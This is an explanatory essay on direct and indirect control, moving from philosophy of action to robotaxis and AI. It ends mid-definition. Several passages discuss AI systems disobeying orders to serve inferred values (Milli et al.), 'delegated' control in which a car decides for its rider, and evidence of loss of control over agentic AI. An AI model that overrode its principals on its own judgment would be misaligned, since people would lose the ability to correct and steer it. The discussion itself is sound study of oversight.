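# Direct and indirect control, and how far people can oversee AI systems

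## What direct and indirect control are

A person controls something if they can reliably bring it into line with their plan across a range of circumstances. Some control is direct. Most people, for example, can raise an arm without doing something else to make it rise. Much control is indirect, which means that a person controls one thing by controlling another that brings it about, as when someone warms a room by turning a dial. Philosophers of action use the distinction to work out what a person does when they act, and it comes up in debates about free will and whether people can choose what they believe. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because someone who uses an AI system usually does one small thing directly, such as typing an instruction, and the result depends on what happens after that.

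Nyholm (2022) illustrates the distinction with four everyday cases in *A new control problem?*, a philosophical paper on the control of robots and AI. A driver who wants to go right turns the steering wheel to the right. A passenger who wants to go right asks the chauffeur, and gets the same result if the chauffeur is "willing and able" to follow instructions. A person who decides to raise an arm simply raises it. A person in a bad mood cannot become cheerful just by deciding to, but can do something that usually lifts their spirits, such as drinking hot chocolate, listening to jazz or running through the woods.

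### Two indirect routes

Nyholm classes both the chauffeur and the hot chocolate as cases of indirect control, but they work quite differently, and the difference matters a lot when machines are involved.

The runner has learned that running tends to lift their mood, so they run and wait for the effect. If they come home as gloomy as they left, they have to notice that the run failed and try the chocolate instead, because nothing in the run itself corrects the failure. The runner relies on knowing a causal route, a chain of causes that leads from what they can do to what they want. That knowledge can be thin. People run to cheer themselves up for years without any idea of the physiology.

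The chauffeur is an intermediary, someone who receives an instruction, interprets it and carries it out by making their own decisions. The passenger needs to know almost nothing about driving, and if the road is closed, a good chauffeur finds another without waiting for a new instruction. But the passenger depends on the chauffeur in ways that a person does not depend on a cup of chocolate. The chauffeur has to hear the instruction, understand it as the passenger meant it (even a short instruction can have several meanings), know how to drive, and be willing to go there.

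A chauffeur differs from a known cause, such as chocolate, in how they respond to new circumstances. In a situation that neither of them has met before, the chauffeur may do something new because of what they think the passenger wants. This is why people hire chauffeurs, and also why a chauffeur can go wrong in ways that chocolate can't. The difference is harder to see in familiar circumstances, where the passenger asks for a right turn and the chauffeur usually makes one. A passenger who has ridden with the same chauffeur for ten years may well think of them as just a complicated known cause.

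### When control counts as direct

Philosophers writing on free will had used the phrase "direct control" for years without saying much about what it is. In *Direct control*, Mele (2016) knew of nothing close to a full account and did not try to give one, but proposed that a person's control over X is direct only if it does not consist solely in controlling something else, Y, that does not include X.

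Suppose Joe ties a rope around a log and pulls the log to a woodpile. Joe controls the log only by controlling the rope, so his control over the log is indirect. He controls the rope only by moving his body, so his control over the rope is also indirect.

The word "solely" in the condition matters when there are two routes to the same result. If Joe hoists his right arm with a rope that he pulls with his left, he controls the right arm indirectly. If he also lifts the right arm with its own muscles, the rope is no longer his only means, and the condition leaves room for direct control. The phrase about inclusion deals with a different case. When Joe raises his arm, he thereby controls the pair consisting of his arm and his sleeve, which is strictly speaking something other than his arm. The phrase keeps us from concluding that he raises the arm indirectly, by way of the pair. The condition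 is necessary for direct control but not sufficient. The moon meets it, because Joe does not control the moon through something else, yet he does not control the moon at all.

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, a book on control, skill and action, turned Mele's condition into definitions of direct and indirect *voluntary* control. A person has voluntary control over a result when, across a suitable set of circumstances, they bring it about often enough when they plan to, nothing such as a phobia stops them from forming the plan, and nobody compels them. Shepherd does not count handing one's wallet to an armed robber as voluntary, even if it goes exactly as intended.

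A person then exercises direct voluntary control over a result on a particular occasion if:

1. they possess voluntary control over it across a comprehensive set of circumstances, of which this occasion is one;
2. they exercise a sufficient degree of voluntary control in bringing it about this time;
3. they do not bring it about by exercising voluntary control over something that does not include it.

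Shepherd defines indirect voluntary control by keeping the first two clauses word for word and reversing the third. The person brings about the result by controlling something else that does not include the result.

In the evening run example, clause 1 requires that when the runner tries to cheer themselves up on ordinary bad evenings, real or hypothetical, they succeed often enough. If running works one time in fifty, the runner has no voluntary control over their mood by that route, direct or indirect. Clause 2 concerns tonight's run and excludes luck. If the runner's mood lifts because an old friend telephones halfway round, they exercised voluntary control only over *trying* to cheer up. Clause 3 determines whether the control is direct or indirect. A mood is not part of a run, so any control the runner has over their mood is indirect.

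Shepherd's third clause omits Mele's "solely", so the two wordings give different results if Joe lifts his right arm with muscle and rope together. The omission looks unintended, since Shepherd says to understand directness in Mele's terms. It doesn't affect ordinary cases.

Clauses 1 and 2 are the same in both definitions, so indirect control is not a weaker form of control. Shepherd accepts this and finds the distinction less interesting because of it, since he sees little reason to care that a process took several steps if the person has just as much control over the result.

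### Basic action

A more traditional explanation of directness uses the idea of a basic action, which a person can perform without performing any other action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* includes an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which someone flips a switch, turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. They turn on the light by flipping the switch, and they flip the switch by moving a finger, but they normally do nothing further in order to move the finger, so moving it is the basic action. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that the rest is up to nature.

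One possible view is that direct control is just control over one's basic actions. Mele adopts something close to this as a working assumption, in two versions. In one, a person directly controls the action itself, such as raising an arm. In the other, the person directly controls the event within the action, such as the arm going up. Mele does not choose between them, and Shepherd sees no reason why a person could not directly control both.

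But Shepherd declines to define direct control in terms of basic action, because he thinks action has to be explained in terms of control. An arm movement is something a person does, rather than something that happens to them, partly because they exercise control in making it. Explaining direct control as control over basic actions would therefore be circular. Mele's condition avoids this problem because it mentions only what a person controls and what they control it by.

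Philosophers also dispute whether the notion of a basic action makes sense. Douglas Lavin argues that it does not, and that causal theories of action, which treat an action as a bodily event with the right sort of mental cause, depend on it. Shepherd, who holds a causal theory, replies that his theory does not need basic actions. He can explain turn by turn how he bikes to the pub, but all he can say about how he twitches his thumb is that he forms the intention and directs some effort towards it. He attributes this to the limits of what he knows about his thumb. A being with much finer knowledge of its own muscles could describe the stages of the twitch, and then the stages of each stage. Such a being could presumably also control the twitch by controlling its stages, so even if we drop the word "basic", control that is direct for one agent may be indirect for another.

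### Strict and graded directness

Read strictly, Mele's condition makes nearly all control indirect. A driver controls the car's direction by turning the wheel, and turns the wheel by moving their arms, so on this reading Nyholm's driver steers indirectly, just as the passenger does. The distinction would then be useless for cars, and for machines generally, since people operate machines by moving their bodies. Some philosophers count slightly more as direct. Mele points out that some accounts of basic action include fully pressing a computer key, and John Bishop writes that someone who presses a button directly controls the button. But a car's direction is further removed from the driver's movements than a button is from the finger pressing it.

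Nyholm instead treats directness as a matter of degree. He writes that control can be "more or less direct" and calls steering a "fairly direct" form of it. In this sense, control is more direct when fewer steps lie between a person's decision and the result.

Counting steps is imprecise, because one can always split a step in two (hand to wheel, wheel to steering column, column to tyres). The comparison is most reliable where one route contains the other. The passenger speaks, the chauffeur hears and decides, and then the chauffeur's arms, the wheel and the tyres do what they would do for any driver. The passenger's route is the driver's route with extra steps at the start, so it is less direct however one counts. The chauffeur and the evening run have no such overlap, and there is probably no answer to which is more direct.

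From here on, "direct" has the graded sense unless the word "strictly" stands in front of it.

### Completeness, degree and robustness

Control can be direct without being strong, though the two are easy to confuse. At least three properties do not follow from directness.

Direct control does not have to be complete. Mele imagines Sol, a subject in a neuroscience experiment who must decide at each tone whether to press the Q key or the P key. The keyboard contains an indeterministic randomizer, so there is always a small chance that the key will stick before it reaches the switch underneath. Sol therefore never has complete control over whether a key goes all the way down. But when he tries to press a key and it does go down, he has pressed it as directly as anyone presses a key.

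Sol can move a finger directly without having complete control over it. Mele argues this by moving the randomizer into Sol's brain, where it occasionally stops an intention from producing any movement. When the finger does move, Sol still moves it directly. Shepherd agrees about Sol, and points out elsewhere in the book that if voluntary control had to be failproof, nobody would have any. Even the best free-throw shooters in basketball miss between 5 and 10 percent of their shots in games.

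Shepherd measures degree of control as a success rate. He takes a fixed goal and a fixed set of circumstances in which a person pursues it, then divides the number of successes by the number of circumstances. In his example, a darts player called Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances and hits it in 11, so his control over hitting the bullseye is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control over those easier results is 0.46 and 0.82. The throw is equally direct in every case, but his degree of control varies with how exact the result has to be.

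The set of circumstances has to be large, because a single success shows very little about control. Shepherd describes a hopeless batter, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, swings with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits one. The result matches his intention, but he had almost no control over it, because he would most likely have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher.

Extra steps can lower the degree of control because each one can fail. Suppose a passenger's instruction passes through three links, and each link works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole route then works about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is worse than any link alone but still far better than Bill's bullseye. A longer route is therefore not always worse, and Shepherd warns against assuming that people have more control over something merely because they control it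 directly.

Robustness is the range of circumstances over which control holds up. In Nyholm's example, a skilled driver keeps control of the car in good weather and bad, whether alert or tired. A less skilled driver may manage only in good weather or when alert. On a dry road at noon, the two might do equally well and steer equally directly, so watching them only then would not show which was more skilled. *The Contours of Control*, an earlier paper by Shepherd, uses an extreme case from the 1997 NBA Finals, when Michael Jordan played the fifth game with the flu, leaned on his teammates during timeouts, and scored 38 points.

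Because control varies in this way, Shepherd resists reducing it to one number. The same person with the same goal might have control of 0.8 across one set of circumstances, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. The average is about 0.59, but it hides both the reason for the differences and the 0.26, which would matter most to a passenger.

### Five aspects of control

Success rates measure what a person's control achieves. Nyholm also considers the means a person has for control, and lists five aspects without claiming that the list is complete: whether the thing follows one's wishes or instructions, whether one understands it, whether one can monitor it, whether (and how precisely and how often) one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. The table applies them to the driver and to the passenger with a chauffeur.

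| Aspect | Driver | Passenger with a chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with one's wishes | The car goes where the driver points it, as far as their skill allows | The car goes where the passenger asked, if the chauffeur understood and is willing |
| Understanding | Has to know how the car responds to wheel, pedals and road | Has to know the destination; can be ignorant of driving |
| Monitoring | Watches the road and feels the car all the time | Can watch the road, or look at a phone |
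| Intervention | Small corrections at any moment | Spoken requests, which are coarser and take effect later |
| Power to change or stop | Brakes or turns off | Asks for a halt or a new destination; the chauffeur has to comply |

The passenger's column isn't worse in every row, since with a good chauffeur the car may follow the passenger's wishes better than if the passenger drove. The passenger gives up most on intervention, because saying "a little to the left" is a poor substitute for steering. Much of the understanding now lies with the chauffeur. Nyholm allows that several people can hold different aspects of control over the same thing. Someone who held all five in full, and robustly, would have the maximum amount of control. Nyholm thinks it possible that, with some AI systems, many people will each have a small share and nobody will have the maximum.

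A person who keeps only the monitoring keeps little control. For example, an owner might never ride in the car and only read the chauffeur's logbook the next morning. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call this oversight. They use "control" only for operational measures meant to prevent failures, applied before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for review after the fact and for supervision at the level of management or policy. Below, "oversight" also covers watching a system as it works, as long as the watcher has some power to correct it. The owner with the logbook has that power if they can give the chauffeur different instructions tomorrow, although they can't change yesterday's trip.

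## How control through a known cause works: moods, sleep and beliefs

People can't fall asleep just by deciding to, but they can turn off the light, put the phone in another room and lie still. This is control through a known cause, and it follows a fixed order. The person wants a state they can't produce at will. They know of something that tends to cause it, and they can do that thing or set it going. They act, wait, and then check whether it worked. If it didn't, they repeat the action or try a different one.

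Moods suit this procedure well. The evening runner can ask at the front door whether they feel any better, and asking does little harm. Sleep is more awkward, because a person has to be awake to check whether they are asleep, and checking may help to keep them awake. They can only find out properly the next morning, when it is too late to try anything else. So they adjust their methods over several nights, perhaps by giving up coffee after lunch for a week to see whether that helps.

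### What the person has to know

Emma comes home feeling a little sad and puts on music that she knows will cheer her up. Debus (2016), in *Shaping Our Mental Lives*, uses this case to work out what people need to regulate their own minds. Emma has to be able to steer her mood towards a goal, which requires being able to intervene in it. For Debus, an intervention brings about a change that would not have happened otherwise. If Emma's sadness always lifts by eight o'clock, with or without music, then turning the music on at half past seven gives her no control over it.

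Emma also has to understand some of the factors that shape her mood, how they affect it and how she can use them. Debus considers this understanding fairly sophisticated. It includes the link between kinds of music and kinds of feeling, as well as facts about Emma in particular, such as that she likes this music although other people detest it. Someone trying to remember where they left their keys needs to understand much less. They ask themselves where the keys are and hope that a memory will come up, without knowing how asking helps them remember.

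Debus argues that people's interventions on their own minds are rarely both direct and precise. She calls an action precise if the person can predict and control the resulting changes specifically enough. Putting on music is indirect, and so is doing breathing exercises to dull a pain. Sitting down to think about whether to abolish the death penalty may be direct, but it is imprecise, because anyone who could predict where the thinking would lead would already have a view. Perception is an exception. For example, a person crossing a freshly fertilised field can hold their nose and know exactly how that will affect what they smell.

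Debus concludes that people's control over their minds is fragile compared with their control over ordinary physical things. This is plausible, but the comparison depends a good deal on her examples. One of her simple physical cases is pedalling harder to make a bicycle go faster. The rider acts on the pedals, which pull the chain, which turns the wheel, so by her own definition this control looks indirect too. She grants that digging a hole with a mechanical digger is indirect, but replies that such cases are usually complex. The bicycle example suggests a different explanation for the fragility, which is that moods don't respond as quickly or as consistently as a bicycle does.

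Debus also considers an objection that she credits to Joseph Raz. Emma only wants to feel more cheerful, and if her goal is that vague, it may not matter that her method is imprecise. Debus answers that precision still helps when the goal is loose. An archer who only has to hit a large wall, at any point, will do worse if she is blindfolded and has no idea where the wall is. But Raz is partly right, because an archer who can see the wall will nearly always hit it, even with terrible aim.

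### Beliefs and the light switch

Beliefs are harder to manage than moods, because people usually believe what the evidence seems to show, whatever they want to be true. In 1988 the philosopher William Alston graded the kinds of control people might have over their beliefs. The table follows the account of his grades in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) ("doxastic" means "about belief").

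| Grade | How the person gets the result | Ordinary case | Belief case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Just by deciding | Picturing a pink elephant | Believing something at will |
| Non-basic immediate control | Right away, by doing something else | Opening a door | Opening a book to see the first word on page 3 |
| Long-range control | Over time, in between other activities | Lowering one's blood pressure | Choosing sources and company so as to end up with a particular belief |
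| Indirect influence | Without aiming at it, or too unreliably to count as control | Becoming more open-minded through one's habits | Seeing more of relatives with different politics, and drifting towards their views |

People control whether they picture a pink elephant much better than they control which one they picture. Debus points out that someone who tries to imagine one may get a huge creature in the middle of the room or a cute little drawing.

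Alston thought that people have too little control of any kind over their beliefs for it to make sense to call those beliefs permitted or forbidden. A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), sets out his reasons. Nobody can believe an obvious falsehood at will. Where the truth is unclear, people who seem to choose a belief have often only decided to act as if it were true. Looking for more evidence doesn't affect most beliefs that come from perception or memory. Where it does have an effect, it lets people control whether they reach a view, but not which one. In the longer term, people can read selectively, seek out believers or even try hypnotism, but Alston held that these methods very rarely produce the intended belief.

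In his last argument, he assumes that someone with control usually succeeds when they try. That seems right, and it explains why Pascal's advice belongs in the bottom row. Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet, and he told readers who accepted the argument but couldn't make themselves believe to go to mass and take holy water. Some of them may have come to believe this way, but nobody could rely on it working. Shepherd has a similar doubt about long plans in general, and finds it odd to say that an undergraduate has voluntary control over getting a PhD.

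Richard Feldman answered Alston with the example of a person in a dark room who believes that the light is off but would rather believe that it is on. They flip the switch, see the light come on, and now believe that it is on. This is control of Alston's second grade, and it is reliable as long as the light works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*, the example generalises to any belief for which a person controls the evidence, and philosophers now broadly agree that people have some indirect control over what they believe.

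Most beliefs can't be controlled in the way Feldman's light switch example describes, though. The person in the example gets a belief by making it true, which is possible only for facts they can change. *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* opens with a belief that no one can get this way, that the late television presenter Mister Rogers is still alive and thinks fondly of the writer. Alston could accept Feldman's example without giving up much, since he only needed to show that people lack control over most of what they believe.

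In *Believing at Will*, Hieronymi (2009) pairs the switch example with one from Thomas Kelly about a parent who wants to believe that their children are safe at home and makes a phone call. The cases differ because flipping the switch makes the belief true, while phoning home only lets the parent find out whether it is true. If the children aren't there, the parent ends up with the belief they didn't want. The parent controls whether they find out, which is the limited kind of control that Alston had already allowed.

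Hieronymi accepts that people can bring themselves to believe things, but denies that this is believing at will. She borrows Bernard Williams's example of a person who gets themselves to blush "by a route", such as walking into an embarrassing situation. She argues that shortening the route wouldn't turn belief into a voluntary act. Someone who could make soup merely by deciding that there should be soup would find it easier to make, but their soup-making would be no more voluntary than anyone else's. In her view, nothing can be both a belief and an intentional action, because a believer has to answer for whether the belief is true.

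*In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* has a good reply, which is that forming a belief might be like forming a band. Someone who schedules regular practices with other musicians brings it about that they are in a band, but they are also simply forming a band. Both sides accept that people sometimes get a belief they wanted by acting on its causes, and they disagree about what to call the result.

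### When trying gets in the way

In *States That Are Essentially By-Products* (1983), a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster argues that no deliberate method can produce certain mental and social states, which come about only as by-products of actions done for other ends. Spontaneity is one of them, because someone who sets out to be spontaneous is already following a plan. Elster warns against two mistakes. The first is trying to bring about such a state because it is desirable, which is bound to fail. The second is explaining such a state in somebody else as the result of that person's efforts, when it is a sign that the person made no such effort.

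Trying to be spontaneous defeats itself because of what spontaneity is. Nothing in the idea of sleep rules out falling asleep by trying, and people might have been able to do it on demand. Most insomniacs find that trying makes things worse, but experiments would have to show whether trying to sleep, or trying not to think about something, defeats itself.

Wegner and colleagues (1987) ran the best-known experiment on suppressing thoughts in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. They asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they did. The students thought of it more than once a minute on average. They then spent five minutes thinking about a white bear on purpose, and it came up more often than it did for students who had thought about it on purpose from the start. In a second experiment, the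 researchers told some students to think of a red Volkswagen instead of the bear. These students were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards. Thinking of the car gave them, in effect, an indirect way to control a thought they couldn't simply stop.

Later studies found the same rebound. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) combined 28 controlled studies in a meta-analysis and found a small to moderate effect, depending on the kind of thought and how the experimenters counted it. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, looked separately at the effects during and after suppression. Thoughts rebounded afterwards whether or not people had another mental task to do while suppressing them. During suppression, trying to keep a thought away backfired only when people had another task. So a person with nothing else on their mind can keep a thought away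 for a while, imperfectly, but may have it more often later. This is poor control, but Elster's "certain to fail" is too strong a description of it.

Ansfield, Wegner and Bowser (1996) found something similar for sleep in *Ironic Effects of Sleep Urgency*. They told some good sleepers to fall asleep as quickly as possible and others to fall asleep whenever they liked, and played them either restful music or Sousa marches. When the marches were playing, those told to hurry took longer to fall asleep than the others. When the music was restful, hurrying didn't delay sleep.

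Some insomnia therapists use this in a method called paradoxical intention, in which the patient lies in bed with the lights off and tries to stay awake. In *Initial Insomnia and Paradoxical Intention*, Broomfield and Espie (2003) followed 34 people who had trouble falling asleep, first for seven ordinary nights and then for 14 nights in which a randomly chosen group used the method. That group tried less hard to sleep and worried less about it. They also tended to report falling asleep sooner, but movement sensors showed no difference. In *Paradoxical Intention for Insomnia*, Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten trials and found large improvements compared with no active treatment, and smaller ones compared with other treatments.

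To the extent that this works, the patient brings about sleep on purpose by trying to stay awake, so sleep is not one of Elster's states in the strict sense. Taking a sleeping pill is a simpler example of bringing about sleep on purpose. The patient does have to sincerely try to stay awake, because someone who does so while listening for the first signs of drowsiness has gone back to trying to sleep.

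### How much the extra steps cost

Debus treats the length of an indirect route as a disadvantage, but a long route can still succeed more often than a direct attempt if its steps are reliable enough. Suppose a direct attempt to calm down succeeds 80 percent of the time. An indirect method with three steps, each of which independently works 95 percent of the time, succeeds about 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With four such steps the indirect method is still slightly better, at 81 percent, but with five it is worse, at 77 percent.

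The steps in indirect control are seldom equally reliable. Suppose someone who runs to cheer up manages to get out of the door 99 percent of the time, and then gets round the park 99 percent of the time. If the run then lifts their mood 60 percent of the time, the whole method works about 59 percent of the time. Removing one of the easy steps would barely raise that figure, so they would do better to look for something that lifts their mood more reliably.

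The steps are rarely independent. After a bad night, a person may be less likely to go out, to finish the activity and to enjoy it. When several failures fall on the same evening, more evenings are left with none, so the whole route succeeds more often than multiplying the steps' separate success rates suggests.

Checking the result can make up for the added risk of failure in a method with many steps. If a person can notice that the five-step method has failed in time to repeat it, and the second attempt has the same odds, the chance that at least one attempt works is about 95 percent. That estimate is high, because whatever spoiled the first attempt may well spoil the second. The insomniac can't check until morning, so they don't get a second attempt that night.

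### How the route breaks

A cause that works on average may not work for the person relying on it. Suppose a certain kind of music cheers people up 70 percent of the time. That could mean it works for everybody on seven evenings out of ten, or that it works every evening for seven people out of ten and never for the other three. Those three can't control their mood with this music, and they can't learn that from the average. They have to try the music a few times and notice that it does nothing. This is why it matters that Emma knows her own taste as well as what music does for people in general.

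Knowledge of a cause can also go out of date. Emma learned how the music affects her by playing it on ordinary evenings. If she used to play it with someone who has since left her, it may now make her feel worse, and she would have no reason to expect that from past experience. The sleepers who heard marches had a similar problem, because anyone who had only tried to fall asleep quickly in a quiet room could reasonably have thought that trying did no harm.

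Controlling something through a known cause can have bad side effects even when it works perfectly. A sleeping pill may leave a person groggy the next day. Pascal promised that masses and holy water would bring belief, but he also said they would "deaden your acuteness", which is a serious drawback for someone who values their judgement. *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* describes an imaginary pill that changes a person's standards of evidence, so that a football fan can look at their team's losing record and conclude that the team will win the championship. The fan gets the belief they wanted, but they might well bet money on the team, and they would probably start believing plenty of other things on equally bad evidence.

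## How control through a competent intermediary works

A passenger with a good chauffeur can cross a town they have never visited, because the chauffeur knows the streets. But the passenger's instruction passes through several stages before the car arrives, and it can go wrong at any of them.

### From the wish to the station

A person's wish can be based on a mistake. Suppose Ruth wants to catch the 5:40 train to her sister's, but the train leaves at 5:20. A chauffeur who does everything right will still get her to the station too late.

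She then puts part of the wish into words: "The station, please." She leaves out the train, the time and her sister, and many things she would never think to mention, such as that he shouldn't drive on the pavement. This works only if the chauffeur can fill in the missing details he needs. If he doesn't know she has a train to catch, he may take the pretty road along the river.

Ruth's chauffeur has to hear her and understand which station she means. If the town has two, he may drive skillfully to the wrong one. He then chooses the streets, lane and speed, so he has to be able to judge the traffic. He also has to be willing to take her. If he refuses openly, she can call a taxi. It is worse if he agrees but takes a longer route because he charges by the mile, since she may never notice if she doesn't know the town.

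The driver then carries out the instruction, and even if he understood it well, he can get a puncture or miss a turn. Finally, Ruth sees some of the result. She can see the station and the clock, but if she was reading on the way, she probably didn't notice him run two red lights, and she may well hire him again. She can still correct an error she notices during the trip, but if she discovers it on the platform, she has already missed her train.

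A driverless Tesla taxi in Dallas failed at the last two stages in April 2026. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) reports that the car missed an exit, ended up on a highway with traffic moving at 80 to 90 mph, and suddenly slowed down to look for a place to pull over. It also prompted the passenger to get out while it was still moving at 40 mph. A passenger who trusted the prompt would have opened the door at that speed.

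A chauffeur can repair failures from earlier stages, which a rope or a steering column can't do. This can make the journey to the station reliable despite its many stages. Suppose Ruth's words are ambiguous one time in five. If the chauffeur notices three quarters of these cases and asks what she means, she goes to the wrong place because of ambiguity at most one time in twenty.

### Why a thermostat is only halfway there

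A thermostat falls between hot chocolate, which can't misunderstand anyone because nobody has given it a message, and a chauffeur, who gets a message and has to fill in what it leaves out. Someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, which is something like an instruction, and it turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. It can therefore handle some surprises, such as a guest leaving the front door open, without anyone touching the dial. But it responds only to temperature, and always in the same way. If the owner leaves a window open and goes on holiday for two weeks, the thermostat will keep turning the heating on, whereas a housekeeper with the same instruction would shut the window.

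Nyholm reports a distinction from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI that fits these cases. A simple reactive agent produces predetermined reactions to particular inputs. More capable agents have a model of the world, so they can also use information that isn't in their current input. The thermostat is a simple reactive agent. The housekeeper's model of the world includes the owner, who presumably doesn't want to pay for heating the garden. A thermostat that hangs above a lamp will register the wrong temperature, but only the housekeeper can misunderstand what the owner meant by 20.

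Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, gives its rider both direct and indirect control. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the rider picks a temperature, which the climate system maintains. The rider also picks a destination, and the car has to deal with whatever is on the road to get there. The rider can't turn the climate system off completely, and air may keep flowing when it appears to be off, to help the car maintain visibility. Tesla's engineers set this limit in advance for every rider, so the car isn't disobeying, even if it appears to be.

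An intermediary can also refuse a particular instruction because of what it would do. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that disobey, includes a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift the crate and risk dropping it, refuse because lifting it would be unsafe, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. The supervisor presumably wanted the crate across the room and didn't care much how it got there. The dolly still achieves that, so a refusal can reduce a person's control over the method while preserving their control over the result.

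### Four ways to stop a car

To illustrate how much an intermediary should read into an instruction, Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

| Type | What the car does | What the passenger gains | What the passenger gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | A fast response that they can predict from their own words | Protection from anything they forgot or didn't know |
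| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder | Protection from obvious dangers | The choice of exactly when and where to stop |
| Aligned | Infers that they probably need a toilet and pulls in at the first rest stop | What they wanted, without having to spell it out | The assurance that the car will do what they said |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for a command, and stops at the gym because a workout might do them good | Perhaps a benefit they wouldn't have thought of | The decision |

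Explicit control gives the passenger's words the most power, and on a highway it is probably the most dangerous of the four. The passenger may be looking at their phone and not know that a truck is close behind. A chauffeur told to stop would check the mirror first, but a car that obeys literally would brake immediately. Nyholm uses the example to show that more direct control can make people less safe. Literal obedience also gives the same power to anyone in the car, including a child who says "stop" for fun.

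In some emergencies, though, the passenger needs the car to take "stop" literally. If they smell smoke, or see a child run into the road whom the sensors have missed, it is dangerous for the car to keep driving while it looks for a good place to pull over. Robotaxi companies mostly offer implicit control. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, when a rider taps "Pull over", the car looks for a safe spot. Tesla's Stop button likewise makes the Cybercab pull over as soon as it safely can. If that doesn't work, or the danger is immediate, the rider can pull the door lever all the way up, and the car should stop in its lane. This is close to explicit control, but at highway speed, where a sudden stop would be most likely to cause a pile-up, the lever may only make the car pull over.

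Aligned control depends on a guess about what the passenger wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out mathematically when such guessing pays. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to do it. The person knows what they value but sometimes gives orders that don't serve it well. The robot has to infer what they value from the orders. The researchers measure obedience as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered, and they define the robot's autonomy advantage as

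Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and the value is the value to the person. For a robot that always obeys, the two actions are the same and Δ is zero. A robot can therefore do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot which acts on the best possible estimate of the person's values never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. As such a robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best. So a passenger who has used the same car for years would find that it does what they say less often than it did at first, and they would be better off for it.

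The proof assumes that the robot's model of people is right. Suppose a car can travel at 40, 50 or 60 mph, and its designers assumed that a passenger's enjoyment either rises or falls in proportion to speed. Under that model, 60 is best for someone who likes speed, 40 is best for someone who dislikes it, and 50 is never the single best choice. The model leaves out carsickness, so a passenger who asks for 50 because they get carsick at 60 will probably not get it, however often they ask.

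This adapts an example that the paper uses to show why a robot may disobey even a person's first order. In general, a robot disobeys too much if its model omits something the person cares about, and the person may then be better off with a robot that just obeys. If the model instead includes irrelevant considerations, the robot is more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until people can trust the models. That seems right for the car as well. If the passenger asked to stop because they are about to be sick, stopping on the shoulder would be better than driving ten miles to a rest stop.

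### Whether delegated control is still control

Under delegated control, as Brcic and Yampolskiy explain in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), the system decides for itself what the person's long-term good requires and acts on that. Yampolskiy writes that the AI is in control in the gym case, so it is strange to list delegated control as a way for the passenger to control the car. The name is also confusing, because delegation usually means giving someone a task, as Ruth gave the driving to her chauffeur, and Yampolskiy's passenger may not have done that.

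The passenger has some control if they can stop the trip or if they planned it. If they say "No, take me home" and the car turns round, they have standby control, since they could step in even if they rarely do. If they told the car a month ago to drive to the gym every Tuesday and ignore their excuses, it is carrying out their plan, though they may not want to go this evening. If they neither planned the trip nor could stop it, they have no control over where they go, even if they enjoy the gym.

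Self-driving cars already sometimes act without an order in small ways. Waymo programs its cars to pull over, or to stop in the road, when the software determines that this is safest. Most riders would want that, and they accept it when they book a ride. Tesla's Cybercab may pull over or cancel a ride if it detects someone misusing a seat belt. A rider who finds the belt uncomfortable might much prefer to keep going. In that case the car carries out Tesla's plan, so Tesla has control that the rider lacks.

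This affects what counts as losing control of an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of recent experiments, considers Yampolskiy's types from the developer's perspective. It renames aligned control "intention-based" to avoid confusion with AI alignment more broadly. It defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. It leaves out explicit control because literal obedience is unsafe, and delegated control because a system that makes every decision itself is already out of people's control. It also notes that a system that follows its developer's intentions may refuse a user's instructions, as the Cybercab does with the seat belt.

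Uuk and colleagues used this definition to assess 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so the judgement is well out of date for current systems.

One weakness of the definition is that it doesn't distinguish prediction from steering. Ruth can't predict which streets a good chauffeur will take, but she doesn't need to as long as she can count on reaching the station. The review also sets aside cases in which people willingly hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow what the system is doing. People could lose a great deal of control that way even if no system disobeys anyone.

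### Orders that someone might have disobeyed

A chauffeur who turns right when Ruth asks may have been close to refusing. In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed a definition of control by orders that takes this into account. On his definition, a person controls whether something happens if:

1. there is an order that they can give;
2. if they gave it, the thing would happen, in every relevantly similar situation;
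3. if they did not give it, the thing would not happen, again in every relevantly similar situation.

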